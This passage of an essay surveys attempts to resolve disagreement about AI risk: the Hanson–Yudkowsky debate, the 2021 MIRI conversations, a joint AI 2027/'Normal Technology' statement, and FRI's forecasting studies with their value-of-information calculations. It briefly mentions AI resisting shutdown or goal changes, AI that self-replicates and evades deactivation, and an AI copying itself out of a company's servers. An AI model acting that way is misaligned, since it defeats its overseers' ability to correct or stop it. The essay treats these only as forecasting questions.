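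Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small group could improve its own tools fast enough to overtake everyone else, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought the team had not pulled ahead because good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the rise of human brains was a better precedent. He argued that an AI, unlike Engelbart's team, could redesign its own mind and run it on more hardware.

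In an early exchange, a correction left Hanson and Yudkowsky with a much narrower disagreement. Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, and wrote as if such a winner would be "unfriendly" by definition. Yudkowsky replied that he used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, so an AI could be far more powerful than everyone else and still be friendly. Hanson reworded his post. Yudkowsky then agreed with every condition on the list and suggested others, many of which Hanson added. They still disagreed about how much early success would help an AI. Yudkowsky put most weight on how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvements to itself. Hanson was not sure he understood this, and did not see why early success should help an AI any more than it helps a team of people with tools.

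Hanson later summarised Yudkowsky's vision as a few geniuses creating an AI that takes over the world and rules it like a god. Yudkowsky commented that this did not represent his views "even poorly". Hanson offered to correct any errors that Yudkowsky pointed out, but Yudkowsky used the rest of his comment to question Hanson's vision, so readers can't tell which parts of the summary he rejected.

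The next day Yudkowsky used a coin toss to explain why reasonable people go on disagreeing. Suppose your evidence makes you 80% sure that a fair coin landed heads, which is odds of 4 to 1. You tell a friend who has separate evidence, and she answers 25%, or 1 to 3. If she has taken your evidence fully into account, hers must favour tails by 12 to 1, and you should move to 25% too. But if she doubts your judgement and has counted your evidence as only 2 to 1, hers favours tails by 6 to 1. If you still think yours is worth 4 to 1, you should say 40%. You have told each other everything and still disagree, because she trusts your judgement less than you do.

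Hanson and Yudkowsky also had no upcoming event that could show who was right. Yudkowsky estimated that an AI's explosive self-improvement would take either less than a week or more than a century, but he called this reasoning naive, and nobody in 2008 had such an AI to observe. So they argued about which parts of history were relevant and whether economists' models could apply to minds that redesign themselves. They debated the subject again in person in 2011. The book is 730 pages long, including a summary of almost 60 pages by Kaj Sotala.

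### The discussions of 2021

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of chatroom discussions, largely unedited so that readers could see how the arguments had gone. The participants in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* included MIRI staff, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Cotra, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky thought the world would need an AI capable enough to stop every later AGI from destroying it. Such an AI would have to be very good at finding plans that reach a goal, and he considered that ability dangerous in itself. Nate Soares explained the idea by comparing a plan to a laser that must refocus and redirect itself to hit a distant target through fog and past mirrors. People who try to switch the AI off or change its aims are like more fog and more mirrors, so it would be strange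 for a plan to overcome every obstacle except them.

Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's concept was much use for predicting what such an AI would do. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, one reader's notes, describes them as disagreeing about whether abstractions like this one and recursive self-improvement apply neatly to the real world. It would have been hard for them to bet on that. They disagreed about which ideas to trust in the absence of evidence, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had.

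Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement, about how AGI would be developed, was closer to observable events. In MIRI's summary, Christiano argued that systems such as GPT-3 were already essentially the right technology, and that developers would scale them up over decades with gradual and predictable effects. Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once someone did, it would probably come as a surprise and soon be powerful enough to save or destroy the world. MIRI employed Yudkowsky, so Christiano might have summarised his own side differently. The usual name for Christiano's view, "slow takeoff", also caused trouble. In the transcript of their first discussion, which starts from an article by Christiano, Yudkowsky objects to the article's framing because people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

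The participants looked for questions on which their predictions would differ. In the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big an advance AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had been. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the quality of chess programs over time and say whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump. This was a good question because they could look up the answer.

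New results were harder to use. In a later discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky called one result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He thought another result, that a program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, might refute Christiano's view of modern AI outright. But Yudkowsky had trouble working out how many frames an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, so it was hard to say whether EfficientZero had broken with the trend or continued it.

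The difficulty probably came from the views themselves. Christiano expected steady trends, so a large jump would count against him, but only if the two had agreed beforehand on the trend and on what counted as a large jump. Yudkowsky thought the path to AGI was hard to predict, so several years of steady progress would not count much against him. They did end up with different forecasts of how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but someone could be right about that and wrong about the intelligence explosion.

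### A statement by both sides

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, met Kapoor, a co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", at a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. They and Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

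The statement has eleven claims, and the authors often say where their agreement stops. The table gives the main examples. They use "strong AGI" to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides agree that | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that | Narayanan and Kapoor add that |
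|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | it may stop being normal somewhat earlier | their framework may still be useful if strong AGI comes gradually |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | people will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | developers will probably fix this within ten years | it will probably take much longer |
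| Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | alignment is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | other controls will help to manage AI's effects |
| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | AI that automates AI research could cause an intelligence explosion | a lack of real-world data, for example, could prevent one |

The authors also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal. Together with the first claim in the table, this comes close to meeting Sabien's standard. If strong AGI arrives soon, the normal-technology view has failed, and if it doesn't, AI will look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This is real progress, because Scott Alexander had thought recursive self-improvement was the crux and Narayanan and Kapoor had not. But much of the agreement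 follows from the definition of strong AGI, since few people would call a technology normal if it could do virtually everything people can. The authors have also moved their disagreement to whether strong AGI will arrive soon, which may take ten years to find out.

Some of the other agreements are easier to reach because of their wording. The authors say that before strong AGI, automating part of AI research will speed up the whole "but not dramatically". If AI did 70% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 3.3 times as fast, and the authors might disagree about whether that is dramatic. They also say it is possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will saturate every capability benchmark in the reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, meaning that it matches or beats human experts on all of them. Someone who gives this a 10% chance and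 someone who gives it an 80% chance can both sign that sentence.

The agreement about dates was narrow and recent. All five say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, whose median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, say they agree "only barely". Seven months earlier, when the three published AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the other two's was 2031, so Kokotajlo could not have signed the same sentence then. His forecast had moved closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he had not accepted their reasons for it.

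The authors want developers to be open about their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to test systems during training as well as at the end. They also want whistleblowers to have stronger protection and governments to have enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing. They think that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended some of this, but the claim that alignment is unsolved goes further than their earlier emphasis on developers' advantages over deceptive models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

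These are good candidates for robust policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt there will be an intelligence explosion, but they can support rules against secrecy because such rules would also help the public deal with ordinary accidents. The statement leaves out the policies most likely to divide its authors, such as licences for training large models, export controls, limits on open release and a deliberate slowdown, so it is of little help to an official who has to decide on one of these.

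### Is there a middle ground?

Before the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, against mixing the two views. They thought a middle ground was hard to find because each view has its own account of how technology changes society, and said that if they were wrong, they were more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. They also suggested that readers looking for a moderate position might find that "AI as Normal Technology" already is one, since it compares AI to electricity and is considered sceptical only in Silicon Valley.

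The joint statement, announced in the same article, does not refute this. Common ground is different from middle ground. If one person expects a river to rise by one metre and another expects ten, they can agree that it will rise and that the town should install a gauge, but their agreement gives nobody a reason to expect five metres.

Still, their argument against a middle ground seems too strong. A person can be unsure which view is right without mixing them. Someone who gives strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years can plan for both outcomes without contradicting themselves. The accounts of how AI improves also differ partly in degree. A person could consistently believe that some feedback from real use is necessary but that developers can get it in five years instead of fifty. Lifland's median of 2035 already allows for considerable delay.

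### Who takes part, and which questions they choose

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, and had taken part in eight to ten such conversations in a year. People can clear up misunderstandings as they arise, and they are less afraid to ask stupid questions because someone edits the conversation before publication. But these participants wanted to understand each other. Someone who thinks the other side is dishonest, or only serving its employers, is unlikely to spend two days at a workshop with them. Only three of the five people who wrote AI 2027 signed the statement. Alexander, whose reply Narayanan and Kapoor had found hard to answer, did not.

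The authors looked for disagreements at the workshop and found none, which suggests that the two views do overlap in the near term, at least as Larsen and Kapoor hold them. But when the authors turned this result into a list of agreed claims, they had an incentive to prefer wording that all of them could accept. CFAR recommends giving everyone the same ten or fifteen open questions and having them write down their answers before any discussion. If each author had privately put a probability on every claim before drafting began, readers could see which agreements were close and which depended on words like "possible".

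One reader of the statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had no answer yet, but said they were working together on metrics to show in advance which of the two futures is coming.

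## Forecasters who disagree, working together to find cruxes

The joint statement left open what evidence would change each side's mind. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked two opposed groups of forecasters much the same question and had them answer in probabilities. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a subject design and carry out a study of it together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method as an alternative to the exchange of critiques and replies in academic journals, where opponents rarely concede anything.

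*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration as a way for opposing scientists to design decisive tests together. A neutral umpire often makes each side show that it can state the other's view fairly, and both sides then agree in advance which results would change their minds. Psychologists can then run the experiment, but people who disagree about whether AI will destroy civilisation by 2100 cannot. FRI therefore asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and to forecast how each answer would change their views.

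### What the 2022 tournament left unexplained

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) already knew that experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation, according to FRI and Hadshar. About half were superforecasters and half experts on AI or other dangers. FRI gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI.

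The two groups often made similar forecasts about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, a small difference compared with their disagreement about extinction. Some readers thought the participants hadn't argued enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never met the case for extinction by AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time should have agreed more.

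### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

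Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps annual world output below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and intervened on the project's forum when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible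 cruxes. FRI collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned, before | Concerned, after | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

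Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now put more weight on an AI takeover that stops short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news without talking to the other side, so it can't tell how much of the decline the collaboration caused.

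*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) is a version of the study published in the journal Risk Analysis. Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the first report's subtitle mentioned its "potential and pitfalls".

### Did they understand each other?

FRI had four hypotheses about the cause of the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

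To check whether the groups had understood each other, FRI asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. The lists matched well. Both groups knew the sceptics' main points: many separate things would have to go wrong by 2100, killing everyone is very hard, and theory without real examples deserves little weight. Both also knew the concerned group's points, including that alignment is hard, that progress is fast, and that companies have reasons to be careless. But the sceptics also listed the argument that people should guard against extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the danger is likely. The concerned participants used this argument much less.

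Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and listing someone's arguments is easier than passing Caplan's ideological Turing test. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger says he has seen no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. The study didn't test that, but a shortage of time is a weak explanation for the disagreement, since the sceptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group and their median hardly moved.

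### How much is a question worth?

To test the hypothesis about the years to 2030, FRI needed to measure how good a crux is. Let U be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C a possible crux. Each forecaster gives P(U), the chance of U; P(C), the chance of C; and P(U|C), the chance of U if C happens. These three numbers determine the fourth, the chance of U if C does not happen, because a consistent forecaster's two possible future beliefs must average back to the present one:

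P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

FRI calculated the fourth number this way instead of asking for it. The rule also helps detect inconsistent answers. If someone gives C a 20% chance, and U a 10% chance if C happens, then U must have at least a 2% chance overall, so they can't also give U a 1% chance. FRI dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with one forecaster from each group:

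| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Belief if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Belief if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two, weighted by their chances | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected shift, in percentage points | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the highest possible value | 5.2% | 9.5% |

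Both sets of numbers average to the starting belief, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0 and 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0. The expected shift is the average size of the change in either direction. It is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 points for the concerned forecaster and 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.95 points for the sceptic.

Measured in points, the concerned forecaster learns eight times as much. FRI chose a different measure because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%. It starts from the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to C to improve their log score on U:

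VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average score a person loses by forecasting q when the right forecast was p. The values in the table come from this formula with base-10 logarithms. FRI then divides each value by the maximum possible VOI, that of an oracle who reveals whether U will happen. This maximum is small for the sceptic, who is already nearly certain, so the sceptic's crux is worth almost twice as much as the concerned forecaster's as a share of the maximum.

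The two examples roughly match what the median member of each group expected to learn from their own best question. They probably flatter the questions, because picking each person's highest score out of more than 30 also picks out some mistakes. The best questions for each group as a whole did worse:

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned, median share of the maximum | Sceptics, median share of the maximum |
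|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the tournament's median superforecaster put extinction by AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
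| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |

Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year, and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment.

VOI is also low for alarming events that a forecaster thinks very unlikely. FRI asked about two "warning shots", in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and then causes an event at least ten times as bad within three years. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it only a 0.25% chance.

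The concerned group's answers to the same question show how unstable such forecasts can be. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the warning shots would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Comparing questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, *adversarial-collab*, is also difficult because participants revised their starting beliefs during the study, so some of the differences may reflect when people answered.

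### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. FRI measures the gap between two beliefs, a and b, by adding what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

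VOD = G now − (w × G if C happens + (1 − w) × G if C does not happen)

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C). FRI converts both estimates to odds, multiplies them, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. The two people should expect to end up closer together if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. A version of this question was expected to close more of the gap between the two participants than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

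| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes w about 22%. If evaluators find the abilities, both become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises much more, so the gap grows to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael becomes less worried and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the gap shrinks by 5.35%, the source of the study's headline figure of about 5%.

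Part of the explanation is mathematical. Blake and Yael each expect that learning the result will, on average, leave their belief unchanged. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, and Yael remained the more worried either way, the expected gap in points would be the same as it is today, and on the logarithmic measure it would stay the same or grow. So we can expect a shared crux to narrow a gap only if people disagree about how likely the finding is. Yael thinks it is about twice as likely as Blake does, so if we take a probability between their estimates, her forecast will probably fall a little.

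Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical example of an almost perfect shared crux. Alice puts extinction by AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think it 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning whether it happens would resolve nearly all of their disagreement. The study's closest real equivalent was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this 43% and the median sceptic 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some would take it as a sign that people can control powerful AI and others as a sign that dangerous AI is coming,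 and the typical pair would end up disagreeing more.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how likely they can consider a large increase in their forecasts. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of reaching 1% by 2030, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities, but thought this only 1% likely. A very surprising event could bring the groups much closer, but the sceptics think such an event unlikely, so a formula that uses their forecasts will give it little weight.

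The question about alignment researchers was the most divisive. Riley, who was concerned, would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates and Claire gave them 1%. On their compromise estimate, the researchers probably won't do so, which would leave Riley and Claire further apart.

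FRI measured these effects one question at a time, and several answers together could close more of the gap. Adding up the percentages would overstate their combined effect, though, because the events are related. If AI can copy itself, for example, it is also more likely to write better AI without permission.

### Asking experts for better questions

The 2023 study may have missed the best questions. *Conditional Trees*, a separate project by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on earlier events.

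In an invented example, an expert first asks whether an AI system will copy itself out of a company's computers by 2030, and gives this a 20% chance. If it does, the expert thinks the next important question is whether the major powers will agree on strict controls by 2050. The expert gives that a 50% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 10% with controls and 30% without them, an average of 20%. If no system has escaped by 2030, the expert asks instead whether AI will do nearly all AI research by 2050. The expert gives that a 25% chance, with a 12% risk of extinction if it happens and 4% if it doesn't, an average of 6%. The overall risk across the tree is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 6%, or 8.8%. The answer in 2030 would change the expert's estimate to 20% or 6%, and determine which of the two 2050 questions to watch next.

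Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, from which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calculated how informative each question was about extinction by AI. According to FRI's summary, *Conditional Trees*, the experts' questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most active AI questions on two forecasting sites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) presented ten of the project's questions to the public.

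This is good evidence that popular questions are poor cruxes, though nobody had chosen those questions to be informative about extinction. The panel of eight superforecasters was also small and probably sceptical. The two groups in the 2023 study valued very different questions, so concerned experts might have ranked the 75 questions differently.

### Can AI supply the forecasts?

Collecting conditional forecasts from people is slow. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts from such systems. These forecasts are cheap, but nobody has shown that they are good. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional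 questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually. They were working on a benchmark to measure its performance.

An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead a policymaker. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have treated each crux as a sign of what the world would be like by 2030. Someone might think that strict US regulation of AI reduces the risk, yet be more worried in a world that has it, because alarming events probably led to the regulation. Alexander suggests that AI could help to separate a condition's effects from what it indicates about the world by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. FRI is testing this in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers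 can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Success in a game would be only preliminary evidence about real politics.

AI forecasters could have screened all 250 ideas in the 2023 study, most of which the participants had no time to forecast. The study would still have needed its participants, because value of information (VOI) measures how much a particular person expects to learn. An AI system might estimate the risk better than Yael does, but it would have to guess what would change her mind.

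### Agreement over a thousand years

The hypothesis about longer-term expectations was better supported than the one about 2030. Both groups expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median concerned participant gave this an 88% chance and the median sceptic 90%. Sceptics thought the remaining tasks could still require people for a long time, that robots would lag behind, and that people might choose not to deploy such systems widely. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never.

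At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being.

| Chance of at least one bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree largely about timing, but their comparison changed both the period and the outcomes. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes over the same period, it was less than five times as high, so most of the fall in the ratio came from including less extreme disasters. In percentage points, the gap before 2100 was larger for the wider set (27 points instead of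 20) and narrowed only over the longer period. (The figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a related problem with the question about displacing humans. It was unclear whether the question covered a world in which people willingly follow AI advisers who serve their interests. Some of the 405-year gap between the groups' forecasts may reflect different readings of the question. There is also almost no evidence that anyone can forecast that far ahead, since most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years.

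In her interview with Karger, Rodriguez took the result to mean that both groups have reason to take many of the same precautions, though with different urgency. Some of the sceptics would agree, including one who thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. But someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations, who will know more about AI.

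### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI chose participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had kept their forecasts below 1% in a tournament that rewarded persuasion, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety, so both groups had probably rejected the other side's arguments before. People with less settled views might have changed their forecasts more. But the sceptics were not unusual among superforecasters, so the study is probably a fair guide to how superforecasters respond to the case for AI risk, though a poorer one to how officials or ordinary machine-learning researchers would respond.

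Poor cruxes explain less of why so few people changed their minds in 2023. They may be why the answers in 2030 will settle so little, but nobody had those answers in 2023. Better questions could only have kept the discussion on points that mattered to both sides. The wording of the question about METR's three abilities did cause trouble. James, a sceptic, pointed out that an AI might only barely have them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong thought that, for models designed for specialised hardware, meeting one of the criteria would take a team of human engineers. Concerned participants could not agree on whether finding these abilities in an AI would be bad news, because danger was close, or good news, because evaluators had caught it in time.

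The groups' trust in different kinds of argument is a better explanation. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right, as Soares had urged Carlsmith to do. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and the concerned group distrusted forecasts based on past technologies because nothing like advanced AI had existed before. It makes sense, then, that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would move sceptics whom months of argument had not. But FRI inferred these preferences from what people said about AI, which the preferences are supposed to explain. Researchers could test the explanation by giving both groups old disputes on other subjects and checking whether the same people again preferred theory,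 and whether they were right.

Social influence is harder to judge. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not update at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of strong new evidence than simply conforming. If so, they were behaving like the friend in Yudkowsky's coin example, who discounts a report because she doubts the judgement of the person making it. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling some participants only that their peers had changed their minds, showing others only the new evidence, and comparing how much each set of participants changed their views.

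## Detailed stories of one future, and role-play games

The forecasters in FRI's study mostly judged one question at a time. Someone can give separate probabilities to a treaty, a theft of AI models and an economic boom without explaining how all three could happen in the same world, but a person who writes a dated scenario has to explain how its events fit together. If a treaty comes into force in June 2028, somebody must have negotiated it, both sides must have had a reason to sign, and each must have some way to catch the other cheating.

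The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how its writers found a gap in their plan while working on the successor to AI 2027. They wanted the United States and China to pause AI development in the story before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they also changed their own policy priorities. The gap would have been easy to miss in an essay calling for a "verified pause".

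The team treats other people's proposals in the same way. Many American strategists want their country to reach AGI before China. The team quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. A scenario writer has to pick one of these before writing the next month of the story.

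Legal liability for AI developers also looks weak inside AI 2027, where the leading company must choose between relying on an AI that may be working against it and losing its lead to China. But if the main danger is criminals misusing AI products, courts could still award damages, and liability might do a lot of good. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says that two people who disagree about liability can then argue about which story is more plausible.

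To find gaps in a story, the team asks whether its world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a country would gain by breaking a treaty, the writer has to explain why it doesn't. One reader objected that this test fails for leaders who act out of ego or on a whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The team had allowed for actors who misjudge their interests, as long as the writer explains why. But a writer who works out each move from an actor's interests will probably still include too few blunders.

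A policy that passes the test may still be bad, because a determined writer can come up with a story in which almost any policy works. For modest proposals, the team suggests asking how much the writer had to change the most likely story before the policy made a difference.

### From vignettes to a five-year story

The practice began on a small scale at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes two workshops at which people wrote vignettes, which are short, concrete histories of the future. They asked others to comment on how realistic their drafts were, then revised them, and repeated this until few objections remained. One purpose was to check whether abstract views about AI, especially claims that it would kill everyone or that some plan would keep it safe, had any plausible concrete version. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes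 workshop*, gave examples of useful comments, such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" He told participants that they could start without literary talent or realistic views.

Katja Grace, who organised the workshop with him, wrote a vignette in 2021 about Pepi, a hand-sized disk that people would carry around from 2025. It would watch and listen, and might tell its owner that there was time to try on one more shirt and still buy a smoothie on the way to the car. A reader can then ask whether other shoppers would put up with being recorded, a question people can easily miss when discussing AI's "situational awareness" in general terms.

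The workshops' rule for when to stop revising a story depends on who comments. If nobody present knows how governments behave, a story with a passive government may survive every round of criticism.

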